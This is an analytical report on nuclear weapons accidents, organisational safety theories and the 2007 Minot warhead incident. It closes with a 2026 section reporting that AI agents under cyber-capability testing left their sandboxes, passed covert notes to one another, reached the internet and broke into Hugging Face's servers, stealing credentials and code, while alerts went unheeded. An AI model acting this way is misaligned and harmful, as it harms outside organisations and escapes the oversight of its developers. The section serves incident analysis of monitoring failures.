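The incident closest to a report of an actual attack came on 28 October. Just before nine in the morning, radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, were running a test tape that simulated a missile launch from Cuba when a satellite came over the horizon. They mistook the simulation for a real attack and told the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) that a missile would hit near Tampa, Florida, at 9:02. Other radars with overlapping coverage should have exposed the error but were not operating. The office that normally told the operators about passing satellites had other work during the crisis. NORAD learned that the report was false when no explosion occurred.

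In his chapter, Sagan writes that the military did not change the relevant procedures after any of these episodes. According to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's list, the fault at Moorestown recurred 17 years later, in November 1979, when an exercise tape running on NORAD's computers showed a full-scale Soviet attack on screens at four command centers. Some aircraft took off. This time officers checked with radar stations and satellite sensors that were working normally, and dismissed the warning within six minutes. The government then built a separate facility for running test tapes. A believer in high reliability can fairly point out that the backups worked in 1979 and that the organization did learn, though only after two false warnings.

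### The bomber over Thule

Sagan gave a chapter to the B-52 that crashed near Thule, Greenland, in 1968, because its mission was a safety measure. The radars at Thule were meant to detect Soviet missiles. If the base went silent, commanders needed to know whether the communication lines had failed or the Soviet Union had attacked. NORAD installed "bomb alarm" sensors at the base to report a nuclear explosion. Strategic Air Command wanted its own source of information, so it kept a bomber circling above.

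The airborne monitor had already proved useful once. On 24 November 1961 Strategic Air Command lost all its links with NORAD and the warning radars. The links had backup routes that seemed independent, including commercial telephone circuits, so it was hard to believe they had all failed by chance. Bomber crews across the United States started their engines. Then a B-52 near Thule radioed the base and reported that nothing had happened there. The outage was a common-cause failure, since all the backup routes ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated.

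But the monitoring plane belonged to the airborne alert force, so it carried hydrogen bombs. In the 1968 accident the crew bailed out of their burning aircraft, which flew over the base and crashed seven miles away. If one of its bombs had produced a nuclear explosion close enough to the base, the radio link would have gone dead, the bomber would have stopped answering and the bomb alarm would have signaled a detonation. Three apparently separate sources would all have indicated a Soviet attack. Sagan found that nobody in the Pentagon or at the command's headquarters had imagined this. The map of bomber routes that the president had approved did not show a flight near Thule, according to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation.

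The high explosive in all four bombs went off, but there was no nuclear explosion, which the story depends on, so the accident does not show that war was close. It does show that the planners had treated the bomber as a source of information and overlooked the danger it posed. After airborne alert ended, Strategic Air Command kept its plans to fly armed bombers over Thule in a future crisis.

### Sagan's three limits

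Sagan's 1995 conference abstract, *Limits of safety*, summarizes his findings as three conditions that limit how safely an organization can manage nuclear weapons.

The best known concerns redundancy. In a very complex organization, extra safety devices often share a hidden weakness, as the telephone routes through Colorado did. Sagan argues in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* that organizations keep adding them anyway, partly because leaders must appear to be doing something after an accident and partly because a new device can bring a unit more money and independence. Strategic Air Command, for example, wanted to control its own warning from Thule.

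Sagan later applied the same argument to guards at nuclear sites. If a site adds guards, they might all fail for a common reason, each might rely on the others to stay alert, or their managers might take more risks. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated a simple security system on a computer and supported two of these three hypotheses. The simulation shows that those two mechanisms are possible, but it is little evidence of how often they operate at real sites. In *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, Bunn replied that the arguments prove only that the number of guards needs careful thought. More guards might still improve security a good deal. The same reply applies to weapons. After Goldsboro, Sandia's engineers looked for safeguards that a single accident would not defeat together.

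Tight coupling limits safety because one failure quickly leads to others. The designers of nuclear forces could not simply loosen the coupling, since a force meant to retaliate within minutes needs it to be tight. Sagan recommended giving up some of that speed. He wanted the United States and Russia to keep small arsenals, store parts of the weapons away from the missiles and aircraft, and put civilians in charge of the warheads.

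The last limit is that people inside an organization have their own interests. After an accident, senior officers have good reason to blame a junior one, because doing so clears them of responsibility and dismissing someone is easier than changing a procedure or a structure. Junior officers know this and report as little as they can. This point was Sagan's main addition to Perrow's theory, which explained more about why people fail to foresee accidents than about why they fail to learn from them.

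Sagan did not think the military had been incompetent. He thought the commands had done better than anyone should have expected, though worse than the public knew. Milan's *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* reproduces the end of the book, where Sagan wrote that political leaders had asked the commands "to do the impossible" by demanding weapons that would always work and never have an accident.

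Goldsboro and Damascus fit the two theories unevenly. At Goldsboro, the break-up of the aircraft defeated several safeguards faster than anyone could have intervened, which makes it an especially clear example of Perrow's tight coupling. Yet one switch held, and the later withdrawal of the unmodified bombs is the sort of learning that high-reliability theorists describe. Damascus developed over hours, so it is a weaker example of tight coupling. It does show Perrow's dilemma about authority, because neither headquarters nor the men at the silo could see the whole system. The reprimand of Sergeant Kennedy is the kind of response that Sagan thought would discourage honest reporting.

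### Could anything prove either theory wrong?

No nuclear weapon has ever gone off by accident, and Leveson and colleagues raise this as an objection to Perrow and Sagan. They add that commercial aircraft, which Perrow also put in his most dangerous category, have a remarkably low accident rate. In their view, Sagan's near misses can be taken as proof of either luck or a robust system.

Near misses can still be evidence for either theory, depending on what stopped them. If a safeguard designed for the purpose ended the danger, the case supports high reliability theory. If the danger ended because an individual happened to be sensible, or because the predicted explosion didn't happen, it supports Sagan's view. On 25 October 1962, a guard at Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing a fence, which turned out to be a bear, and set off sabotage alarms at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin,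 the alarm was wired incorrectly and signaled interceptors with nuclear weapons to take off. Officers checked with Duluth by phone, and someone drove a car from the command center to signal to the pilots on the runway. Phoning Duluth was good practice, but no one would have designed a system that depended on someone driving out to the pilots.

A theory that predicts accidents "sometimes" is hard to refute, because its defenders can always say that the accident has not happened yet. In a note that Leveson and colleagues quote, Perrow admitted that he had perhaps judged how complex and tightly coupled an industry was from a rough idea of how often it had accidents. If so, the match between his categories and the accident record is not evidence for his theory. High-reliability theory is also hard to refute, because after a disaster its supporters can say that the organization did not really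 meet the four conditions.

La Porte replied to Sagan in "A Strawman Speaks Up" (1994), objecting that his group had described how a few unusual organizations worked and had never claimed that good management could rule out accidents. If so, the two theories conflict less than Sagan's test required. But the reply also leaves high-reliability theory of little use for judging whether a particular arsenal is safe enough, since a description of good habits does not show how much risk remains. Perrow welcomed the book and wrote that Sagan had brought the theory of accidents "much closer to maturity".

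The sociologist Lee Clarke, who reviewed Sagan's book in 1993, thought it also refuted the theory that rational leaders make nuclear deterrence safe. Waltz held a version of that theory, and wrote that new nuclear states would look after their weapons because "they have every incentive to do so". Sagan replied that the people who handle the weapons have different incentives from the state. The officers at Malmstrom wanted their missiles ready quickly and later wanted to avoid blame, and neither wish made the missiles safer. This is a strong argument against the idea that a strong interest in safety is enough to produce it, though it does not refute Waltz on deterrence as a whole.

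### Safety as control of the whole system

Writing as engineers, Leveson and colleagues found both theories inadequate. They agreed with Perrow that complexity and coupling increase risk, but objected that he assigned these properties to whole industries, although engineers choose them for each design. Perrow put space missions among the tightly coupled systems, for example, but spacecraft designers use conservative, loosely coupled designs. Leveson and colleagues also cite the accident rates of oil refineries and chemical plants to show that manufacturing is more dangerous than Perrow thought. This example fails because *Normal accidents* lists petrochemicals among the technologies where he expected grave accidents.

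They also argued that both camps confuse reliability with safety. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires, but an accident can happen even when every part is reliable. In 1999 the Mars Polar Lander crashed because a sensor picked up an expected jolt as the spacecraft's legs unfolded. The software's specification required it to treat this signal as a landing, so it shut down the engines while the craft was still above the surface. Duplicating the sensor or the software would not have helped, because both were working correctly. Much of Weapon 1 at Goldsboro also worked correctly in response to an accidental fall.

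Leveson's alternative treats safety as a matter of control. Analysts first list the conditions the system must never violate, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. They then trace what enforces each condition at every level, from equipment to operators, managers and the regulator. They check what information comes back up and whether each person's understanding of the system matches its real state. They also ask how the controls might weaken over time, because a system often drifts toward a point where a small slip can cause a disaster. At Damascus, this analysis would start from the requirement to keep fuel and oxidizer apart, and would soon reach the worn rubber flap and then the loss of all readings once the crew had left.

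Leveson and colleagues argue that Perrow was too pessimistic because he considered only redundancy, which they rank among the least effective and most expensive remedies. They think removing the hazard or simplifying the system is usually better. American weapon designers did both at different times. The separate capsule removed the hazard, and the exclusion region with its strong and weak links made a weapon's behavior in an accident easier to predict. These designs are good evidence against the claim that every safety measure adds complexity. They do not answer Sagan's point about readiness, however, because the military gave up the separate capsule for speed.

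Leveson and colleagues support their method with studies of real organizations. In one, they modeled NASA's plans for returning to the Moon and found that trying to speed up development would shorten the schedule by less than 2 per cent and greatly harm safety. Such results show that people can apply the method, but not that organizations using it have fewer accidents. For very rare disasters, that would take a long time to find out.

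### What 32 accidents without a detonation can show

The Defense Department's official count for 1950 to 1980 is 32 accidents and no nuclear detonations. Suppose, for the moment, that each accident had the same chance *p* of causing a nuclear detonation and that the accidents were independent. The chance of getting through all 32 without one is then (1 − *p*)³². Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives

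*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/32) ≈ 0.089.

So if the chance per accident had been above about 9 per cent, a record this clean would have had less than a one in twenty chance of occurring. Statisticians call this a 95 per cent upper bound. It is a ceiling on what the record allows, and the true chance may be far lower. The bound also depends heavily on which events one counts:

| Events counted, all without a detonation | Number | 95% upper bound per event |
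|---|---|---|
| Accidents that could have led to a nuclear detonation, by Schlosser's count | 16 | 17% |
| The official list | 32 | 9% |
| The secret list of accidents and incidents, 1957 to 1967 | about 1,000 | 0.3% |

Many of the thousand incidents behind the last figure were trivial and could not have set off a weapon, so counting them lowers the bound without showing that the weapons were any safer. Even taken at face value, 0.3 per cent is three thousand times the one-in-a-million limit that Carl Walske set in 1968 for the chance of a nuclear detonation in an accident. The military would have needed about three million accidents without a detonation to confirm that limit from its record alone, at the same level of confidence.

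A substantial risk would also often produce a clean record. If each of the 32 accidents had carried a 2 per cent chance of a nuclear detonation, the chance of no detonation would still have been 52 per cent. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation makes a similar calculation for false alarms and other mishaps that might have led to war. If each of 20 incidents had carried a 1 in 100 chance of disaster, the world would have had an 82 per cent chance of surviving them all, about the same as the chance of surviving one pull of the trigger in Russian roulette. The foundation chose the 1 in 100 figure as an illustration, and no one has measured the actual chance.

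The assumption that accidents are alike is plainly false, and this is where engineering evidence is most useful. A drawing of a bomb can establish what no count of crashes could, that without its capsule the bomb could not have produced a nuclear explosion however many times it crashed. Engineers can also divide an accident into steps and look for evidence on each. In a count, Goldsboro is one event without a detonation, the same as a bomb lost at sea. But the parts that Bickelman examined showed that Weapon 1 had gone through nearly its whole firing sequence, and Sandia's thirty-odd cases of similar switches operating by themselves bear on the step that remained. For newer weapons, engineers can heat and crush the links to find out which fails first, without waiting for an accident.

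Those arguments depend on how well the engineers understand the weapon, and the Yuba City crash, the stockpile reviews of the 1970s and the Drell panel had each exposed gaps in that understanding.

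## 2007 onward: six warheads flown by mistake from Minot, and the reforms

By 2007, American bombers had been off daily alert for nearly 16 years. On 30 August that year, a B-52 flew from Minot Air Force Base, North Dakota, to Barksdale Air Force Base, Louisiana, with six nuclear warheads under its left wing, and nobody on board or at either base knew they were there. Four groups should have checked the missiles before take-off. Investigators found that crews had not been doing these checks properly for years, and that a decade of warnings about declining attention to nuclear weapons had changed very little.

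### Two days in August

The main public account is the *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) by the Defense Science Board, which advises the secretary of defense. General Larry Welch, a retired Air Force chief of staff, led the task force that investigated. The Air Force kept its own, more detailed report classified.

The Air Force was retiring its Advanced Cruise Missiles and moving them from Minot to Barksdale. Workers at Minot replaced the nuclear warheads with dummy payloads, and B-52s then flew the missiles south twelve at a time, with six on a pylon, or rack, under each wing.

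The plan for 30 August named two pylons. Staff of Minot's munitions squadron then replaced one of them with a pylon whose missiles had parts closer to their expiration dates. They wrote the change into the movement plan, but it never reached the documents that crews used for their daily work. Those documents still listed for shipment the pylon dropped from the plan, which still carried its six warheads.

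*The Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (Spencer, Ludin and Nelson, 2012), which drew on more than 100 interviews, describes how the squadron came to have two versions of the plan. The airmen did not use the published maintenance schedule, because they wanted to avoid complexity and possible problems with classified information. Instead, they relied on one inexperienced airman to convey the details in a PowerPoint slide.

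On 29 August crews collected the missiles and loaded them on the bomber. A missile with a nuclear warhead looks the same from outside as one with a dummy. To tell them apart, a person has to look through a small window at the markings on the payload. Four groups had to do this in turn:

| Who | What procedure required | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout crew, in the storage building | Check every missile in the building before any other work began | Did not check properly |
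| Convoy crew, before towing | Confirm the payload | Did not look |
| Crew chief, at the aircraft | Confirm the payload before accepting the load | Signed without looking |
| Aircrew, before take-off | Check each missile on both pylons | Looked at one missile, on the harmless pylon |

Other people also missed chances to catch the mistake. Senator Carl Levin reviewed them with the investigating generals at a hearing in February 2008, printed as the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008). A deputy maintenance chief at Minot noticed that the pylon was the wrong one but did not tell his supervisor. The scheduling office allowed the move without verifying the pylon's status. The aircraft commander did not make sure that his crew had checked every missile. The generals agreed that about 25 people had failed to do something their duties required. General Richard Newton,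 who presented the Air Force's findings to the press, said, "The pylon carrying the wrong weapons was never inspected," as quoted by Baker (2007) in *Air Force Relieves Commanders Involved in Nuclear Weapons Incident*.

Since everyone believed the missiles were harmless, Minot posted no extra guards around the bomber. The next morning the bomber flew more than 1,400 miles to Barksdale, where it stood for nine hours. When a crew came to tow the missiles to storage, they followed their checklist, looked through the window of each missile and found the warheads. By then the warheads had been out of place for more than 36 hours without anyone noticing.

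### How dangerous was the flight?

General Daniel Darnell, the Air Force's deputy chief of staff for operations, told the senators that there had never been an unsafe condition and that the weapons were "always in the hands of America's airmen". When Levin asked whether the pilots had known they were carrying nuclear weapons, Darnell admitted that they had not.

Darnell had good reason to rule out a nuclear explosion, because the weapons were not armed and nobody had supplied electrical power to the pylon. The hearing was less clear about plutonium. Levin pointed to the plutonium scattered at Palomares, and none of the three serving generals could tell him whether the same might have happened here. Welch said that plutonium could not escape unless the high explosive went off, which he thought very unlikely. The Palomares bombs had contained ordinary high explosive, while these W80 warheads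 contained an insensitive type that a crash is far less likely to set off. In written answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee, Darnell put the chance that a crash would break a warhead open and release plutonium at "very small, albeit not zero". He also conceded that a fire might melt some of the plutonium.

Palomares is therefore a poor guide to what a crash in 2007 would have done. But because the crew did not know they were carrying nuclear warheads, they might have dropped the missiles over land to save the aircraft if they got into trouble, and after a crash the firefighters would not have known what they were approaching. Welch was more concerned about deliberate misuse, because someone with access to a warhead could find a way to set off its high explosive and scatter plutonium. The chance of theft that day was probably tiny, since a thief would have had to know where the warheads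 were when the Air Force itself did not. Still, for a day and a half the guards, the custody rules and the pilots' emergency instructions gave no protection.

### How the checks wore away

The first check, in the storage building, should have taken about 45 minutes, and no other work should have started until it was complete. According to the Defense Science Board, crews at the B-52 bases had taken to doing other work during the check to save time. At Minot, they were connecting the trailer to the tow vehicle before the check was finished. That put pressure on the checkers to finish and meant a missile was almost ready to leave before anyone had confirmed what it was.

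Crews also had to mark any pylon that held dummies, so that nobody would confuse it with a live one in the same building. They had once put placards on several sides of the pylon and orange cones around it. By 2007 Minot had reduced this to one sheet of paper placed somewhere on the pylon, and the board could find no written order specifying how to mark it. Live pylons were the ones without a sign, which is sensible in principle because a crew that forgets a sign will treat a harmless pylon as dangerous. But a missing sheet of paper is harder to notice than a missing ring of cones, and on 29 August nobody noticed that the live pylon had no sheet.

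The Air Force prohibited storing live and dummy payloads together until at least 1992. Spencer and colleagues found no record of when the ban ended. Minot mixed them because it was short of storage space.

The Air Force had also dropped signed transfers of custody for bomber weapons, though it kept them for missile warheads. In these transfers, the crews handing over and receiving a weapon compared its serial numbers and signed a formal document. The explanation was that missile warheads regularly left the base for their silos, while bomber weapons normally moved only within the base for exercises. That reasoning did not cover ferry flights between bases, although the missiles on them were supposed to be inert.

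The remaining rules were open to interpretation. The checklists told crews to "verify which payload is installed", but some of the crews the board interviewed did not think this required a physical look. In the early 1990s the Air Force had replaced its regulations with instructions that tended to describe the desired result and leave the method to the unit. The Defense Science Board's *Nuclear Weapons Inspections for the Strategic Nuclear Forces* (2008) considered this unsuitable for nuclear weapons. Even the investigators disagreed about what the rules required: Welch's task force found that the same checklist applied whatever the missiles contained, while Spencer and colleagues wrote that no order had required Minot's crew chief to check missiles on a flight that everyone expected to be nonnuclear.

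Each shortcut saved time or space and for years did no visible harm, a pattern Vaughan calls normalization of deviance. According to Spencer and colleagues, the bomb wing at Minot recognized in the spring of 2007 that people could mistake a nuclear warhead for a nonnuclear one. Staff at the meeting dismissed the idea because they believed there were too many safeguards for it to happen.

Inspectors should have caught the drift, because they regularly examined the same steps that failed in August. But none of them questioned the loss of signed custody transfers in their reports. According to the Defense Science Board, that loss had created "single point failure possibilities" in a field where people had long refused to accept them. Minot's inspection results were usually good. The Air Force often scheduled these visits up to 18 months ahead, so commanders could choose their best people and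 equipment. Inspections of readiness for war had become so limited that some required a unit to prepare only one aircraft.

### Four checks and one assumption

Some illustrative numbers show how four checks can give little more protection than one. Suppose that each crew misses a live warhead once in 100 times and that the crews' mistakes are independent. The chance that all four miss it is

(1/100)⁴ = 1/100,000,000.

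Now suppose that in one movement in 1,000 something leads every crew to assume that the load is inert, so that nobody looks. All four checks then fail together, and the overall chance is

(1/1,000 × 1) + (999/1,000 × 1/100,000,000) ≈ 1/1,000.

The shared assumption makes the failure about 100,000 times as likely. It also changes which remedies are worth having:

| Arrangement | Chance that every check misses a live warhead |
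|---|---|
| Four independent checks | 1 in 100 million |
| Four checks, with a shared assumption in 1 movement in 1,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| The same, but crews are ten times as careful when they do look | about 1 in 1,000 |
| The same, with a fifth check that shares the assumption | about 1 in 1,000 |
| The same, but each crew still looks half the time, whatever it assumes | about 1 in 15,000 |
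| The same, with one extra check that does not depend on the assumption and fails once in 100 | about 1 in 100,000 |

More careful crews and a fifth check barely reduce the risk, because the remaining risk comes from the occasions when nobody looks. Sagan had made the same point about redundancy. A single check that works whatever people believe reduces the risk far more. The old custody document might have been such a check, because Minot kept a sheet for each pylon listing its missiles and warheads by serial number. A crew that had to copy down the warheads' serial numbers would have discovered the warheads. Comparing the pylon's number with the daily work documents would not have helped, because those documents listed the wrong pylon.

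The estimate of one in 1,000 was probably too optimistic for the flights from Minot. Crews expected inert missiles on every ferry flight, so the shared assumption was almost always present. Safety therefore depended mainly on the maintenance shop removing the warheads from the correct pylon every time.

The radar navigator looked at one missile. Picking one of the twelve at random would have given him an even chance of finding a warhead, and looking at one on each pylon would have guaranteed that he found one.

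### Attention elsewhere

The Defense Science Board thought the problem extended beyond the two bases. In 1990 a four-star general ran the nuclear force. In June 1992 the Air Force disbanded Strategic Air Command and divided its missiles, bombers and tankers among commands that had other priorities. US Strategic Command took over planning for nuclear war, but by 2007 the most senior officer there who worked on nuclear matters every day was a lieutenant colonel. On the Joint Chiefs' staff, the equivalent post had dropped from a two-star officer to a colonel or Navy captain.

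B-52 crews and weapons handlers told the board that they spent between 5 and 20 per cent of their time on the nuclear mission. The general in charge of the bombers had put it at 25 per cent, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call* (2008). New B-52 crews practiced a nuclear mission once in a simulator and never in the air. Most of the people who handled bomber weapons had never served on nuclear alert. One experienced B-52 commander told the board that "the nuclear mission is all about procedures; the conventional mission is about operational results."

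Three sets of official advisers had warned about this:

- In 1995 a joint advisory committee found that bomber units were still competent but warned that their nuclear experience would not last unless the Air Force renewed it. Inspections of nuclear readiness had stopped in the early 1990s, which showed the units how little priority the mission had.
- In 1998 a Defense Science Board task force described a steep fall in attention at Air Force headquarters. It also reported that many people in the Navy and Air Force no longer saw the nuclear forces as a promising career.
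- In 2006 another of the board's task forces called senior attention to the management of nuclear weapons "minimal at best".

Senior leaders seemed to welcome each report, but they carried out very few of the recommendations in a way that lasted. Welch told the senators that the department had usually corrected the faults reviewers found, but that the corrections lapsed once attention moved elsewhere.

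The board accepted that there had been good reasons for most of the changes. The Cold War had ended, the United States was cutting its deployed strategic warheads from over 9,000 to no more than 2,200, and it was using its bombers in real wars. No single reorganization was an obvious mistake, but the board objected to the combined effect of the changes, which apparently nobody had examined before 2007.

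There is some evidence that a unit's focus mattered. Minot also had a wing of intercontinental missiles, whose only mission was nuclear. General Douglas Raaberg, who led the first Air Force investigation, did not see the same erosion there. Both wings used the same base, so local conditions alone cannot explain the difference. But the missile crews had also kept the signed custody transfers, so focus may not be the only reason for it.

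The board's members had their own perspective, since most were retired generals and admirals or had worked on nuclear weapons. One was Harold Agnew, the former director of Los Alamos. They wanted national leaders to declare frequently that nuclear deterrence was essential. Someone could accept their findings about checklists and still disagree with them about deterrence, since people can handle a weapon carefully without believing that the country needs it.

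### A last check that worked?

Some officials saw the incident as a local failure that the system had caught. The warheads were never armed, the first crew to follow its checklist found them, and officers promptly told the secretary of defense and the president. Darnell blamed a breakdown of leadership and discipline among "a small group of airmen". An Air Force review led by General Polly Peyer concluded that the service's nuclear weapons were safe and secure.

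The crew at Barksdale made a real check, but it could not have prevented the flight because it came after the warheads had crossed the country and stood all day on a runway apron. The check was also one crew's habit, not the whole base's. The bomber belonged to Barksdale, and the Air Force later removed the colonel in charge of Barksdale's flying operations.

The calculation is also evidence against an isolated lapse. On the illustrative figures above, four failures in a row are 100,000 times as likely if crews sometimes share an assumption as if they fail independently. Someone who had thought independent failures 1,000 times as likely an explanation as a shared assumption should, after Minot, think a shared assumption 100 times as likely as independent failures. The exact numbers matter little, but almost any plausible ones favor a shared assumption. The board's interviews also support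 this explanation, because crews uninvolved in the flight were confused about the rules too.

Senator John Warner noticed that the Air Force seemed to contradict itself by describing both an isolated incident and a long decline in discipline. The evidence favors the long decline. Nobody knows how many earlier ferry flights left Minot without a proper check, because skipping the check on a truly inert missile left no trace.

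### Dismissals and a box of missile parts

The Air Force counted every nuclear weapon in its custody, temporarily barred 90 people from nuclear duties and suspended all ferry flights. In October 2007 it dismissed three colonels: the commander of Minot's bomb wing, the head of that wing's maintenance group, and the head of flying operations at Barksdale. Baker reported that the two at Minot had taken up their posts only that June. They were answerable for their units, but they had been there for less than three months of a decline that the board traced back more than a decade. Thirteen people faced action under military law, and no general was disciplined for the flight.

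The Air Force had not planned to tell the public, and the news came out only because service members leaked it to the *Military Times*. The Air Force's internal report included the words "No press interest anticipated", which Spencer and colleagues took from the *Washington Post*. Secrecy about the location of nuclear weapons was long-standing policy, but expecting no press interest in six lost warheads suggests that the officers involved did not think the matter was very serious.

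Some early reforms dealt directly with what had gone wrong. The Air Force banned storing nuclear and conventional weapons in the same building, tightened the rules on custody, and gave a two-star general sole responsibility for nuclear matters at its headquarters. Minot's bomb wing lost its nuclear certification and did not regain it until it passed an inspection in March 2008.

Inspectors, though, had hardly become stricter. Between September 2007 and April 2008, they made 21 inspections of nuclear units and failed only one. Inspectors from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, a separate part of the Pentagon, took part and judged five of the units unsatisfactory, but the official ratings did not reflect their view. The Defense Science Board thought 20 passes out of 21 would have been hard to believe even when the nuclear forces had the most attention.

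While the Air Force was dealing with Minot, a second mistake came to light. Spencer and colleagues trace it to March 2005, when an Air Force base in Wyoming received ten classified parts for Minuteman III missiles. The parts were the forward sections of reentry vehicles, which carry warheads back through the atmosphere. A manager three months into the job decided that the base had too many and told it to send four to a warehouse in Utah.

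The Wyoming base put the paperwork inside the shipping container and did not mark the outside properly. Warehouse staff never opened the container and stored it in the unclassified section. Nobody at the base asked why no receipt had come back. When warehouse staff later scanned the barcode and got no result, they relabeled the container with a stock number they had picked, which happened to belong to a helicopter battery. Taiwan had ordered helicopter batteries, and in June 2006 the warehouse sent it the missile parts instead. Taiwan's government pointed out the error in January 2007, but the United States took fourteen months to acknowledge it.

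This incident had a similar cause, although it was not a nuclear weapon accident because no weapon was involved. In both cases, a series of people trusted paperwork that listed a load as harmless, and only the people who received it checked what it was. An earlier reorganization also contributed. After the 1995 base closures, the Air Force broke up a San Antonio office that specialized in nuclear parts and divided its work among six organizations, which began treating many of these parts like ordinary supplies. The Defense Science Board's *Independent Assessment of the Air Force Nuclear Enterprise* (2011) reported that very little of the office's expertise survived.

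Robert Gates, the secretary of defense, no longer trusted the Air Force to investigate itself. He gave the Taiwan inquiry to Admiral Donald, who oversaw the Navy's nuclear reactors, and Donald reported in May 2008. Gates then forced the Air Force's civilian head and its chief of staff to resign. This time generals were disciplined as well. James Schlesinger, a former secretary of defense, led a wider inquiry, which published a report on the Air Force that autumn and one on the whole department that winter. Spencer and colleagues found that the investigations broadly agreed that the causes were a failure of leadership and a loss of nuclear expertise.

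### One command and too many inspectors

The largest reform was the creation of Global Strike Command, which took charge of all the Air Force's strategic nuclear bombers and missiles. In early 2008 the Defense Science Board had considered a more modest change, placing the nuclear forces under a single subordinate headquarters, but decided against it because so large a reorganization might delay urgent repairs. In its 2011 assessment, the board's task force reported that the single command had given the nuclear forces a more coherent focus.

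Another part of the Air Force, not the new command, was responsible for storing and maintaining weapons at bomber and missile bases. Most of the people Spencer and colleagues consulted thought this arrangement was untenable. Some very senior officers also told them that the Air Force had rushed into corrective action before it understood the underlying problems.

In 2011 the Defense Science Board judged that the people who handled the weapons were, with few exceptions, professional and disciplined, and that the Air Force had corrected many of the faults. It also found that some emergency measures had become counterproductive, and gave inspections as the main example. Kristensen's article on the assessment, *Defense Science Board*, explains that inspections had become so frequent that units had no time or resources to fix the problems inspectors found. In Europe, 80 to 90 inspectors might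 examine a unit of fewer than 150 people. The board recommended a gradual return to one inspection every 18 months, with extra visits only for units that had failed or were clearly getting worse.

Some Air Force leaders wanted to keep up the pressure until they had restored a culture of zero defects, understandably, since an officer who relaxed inspections could be blamed for the next mistake. But a unit that spends its time preparing for inspections can get good at passing them without becoming safer, and the units at Minot had passed theirs before 2007. Kristensen doubted that the force had ever been free of defects and thought leaders should concentrate on finding and correcting them.

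The drive for certainty also affected the program that decides who may work with nuclear weapons. If an Air Force doctor referred someone to a clinic off base for any reason, the program automatically suspended that person until base doctors approved a return to duty. The board thought such rules created distrust. They also gave people a reason to avoid seeing a doctor, which might make the program worse at finding those who were unfit.

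Equipment and funding had received less attention. Kristensen noted that some hoists for moving munitions were over 40 years old and that nobody was replacing them. He also regretted that the assessment gave few details of how well the units performed. Its finding of renewed professionalism came largely from visits and interviews, and readers could not compare it with inspection grades from before and after 2007.

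### The exam cheating and the long list of repairs

The same task force returned in 2012 and again found the force professional, disciplined and committed, according to the Defense Science Board's *Air Force Nuclear Enterprise Follow-on Review*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Bottom Line* reported that the reviewers also saw better morale and a better inspection system.

The review was dated April 2013. Early in 2014, while investigating illegal drug use, the Air Force discovered that missile officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been cheating on exams. ClearanceJobs' *GAO Makes Recommendations for DoD's Nuclear Oversight Failings* (2021) reports that the secretary of defense then ordered two more reviews. The cheating made test scores useless as evidence of what the officers knew, and outside reviewers had missed it. It did not put a warhead in the wrong place, and an officer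 who cheats on a test may still do the job well.

The cheating also weakened the comparison that had favored the missile force in 2008. Having only a nuclear mission may have protected the missile wings from the careless handling seen among bomber crews, but it did not stop their officers from cheating on exams. One possible reason is the demand for zero defects, which the board had warned about earlier, because people who expect no tolerance for a wrong answer have more to gain from cheating. That link is plausible, but the cheating alone does not establish it.

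The Independent Review Team, which conducted one of the two 2014 reviews, visited 13 Navy and Air Force nuclear sites. Together the reviews produced 175 recommendations, which the department turned into 247 actions. In 2017 Congress told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), its auditor, to follow the department's progress. GAO reported in March 2020 that 91 of the 247 actions were still open and that the department had closed only five since November 2018. By August 2021, according to GAO, the department had closed nine more. That would leave 82 open, about a third of the total, seven years after the reviews.

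There appears to be no more recent public assessment of how well the Air Force handles its weapons. GAO's count of the tasks officials have finished is useful because the reports of 1995, 1998 and 2006 had so little lasting effect, but it does not measure how often crews now look through a missile's window before towing it away.

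## 2026: unauthorized actions by AI agents and how their developers found out

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out a task in many steps, such as writing and running code, without a person directing each one. Before releasing a model, frontier AI developers test how well agents running on it can break into computers. They run these tests in sandboxes, which are virtual computers meant to be isolated from the outside world, and switch off some of the safeguards in customers' versions so they can measure everything the model can do. In 2026, agents at several companies reached the internet from such tests and broke into the systems of outside organizations. OpenAI and Anthropic took between nine days and about seven months to find out what their agents had done.

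### What OpenAI's staff saw before the break-in

From 11 to 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models and datasets. The agents ran their own code on dozens of its servers, collected passwords and keys, and copied four private code repositories. In a technical report published on 26 August, OpenAI traced the problem back to May, when agents in training runs that should have kept them apart began leaving each other notes on an internal server that supplied them with software. By 26 May, some agents had also used the server to reach the internet without permission.

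OpenAI's staff noticed parts of this on three occasions before the break-in:

| Date | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI describes no response |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on the internal network. Responders traced it to a test called ExploitGym, whose agents were using the server to exchange messages and reach other systems | The staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop |
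| 5 July | The agents had overloaded the server until it failed. Responders found signs of an administrator-level takeover | They took the server offline, rebuilt it, blocked the weaknesses they knew of and warned its maker. Tests resumed on 7 July |

The most important decision came on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, when OpenAI staff responding to an alert let the test continue even though they had worked out that agents were exchanging messages and using the server to get at other systems. Eight days later, the leaders handling the server failure did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered. OpenAI reports both facts but does not explain why those leaders had not learned what the responders knew. The June alert is missing from both the table of key events at the end of the technical report and the timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*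 (2026), a shorter account published the same day.

The staff on call had some excuse. ExploitGym tests whether agents can find and exploit weaknesses in software, so anyone watching it expects signs of hacking. Irregular, a security firm that runs such tests for AI developers, complains in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that monitoring tools flag most of what a model is meant to do in them. OpenAI adds that agents can misbehave in ways that don't fit its usual categories of safety or security incident. In early July its security team repaired a compromised server.

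That repair fixed only part of the problem. OpenAI was testing a research model that it did not intend to release and had trained while the message board and the route to the internet were available. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by the end of the next day, agents running on that model had found a new route to the internet and set up a new message board.

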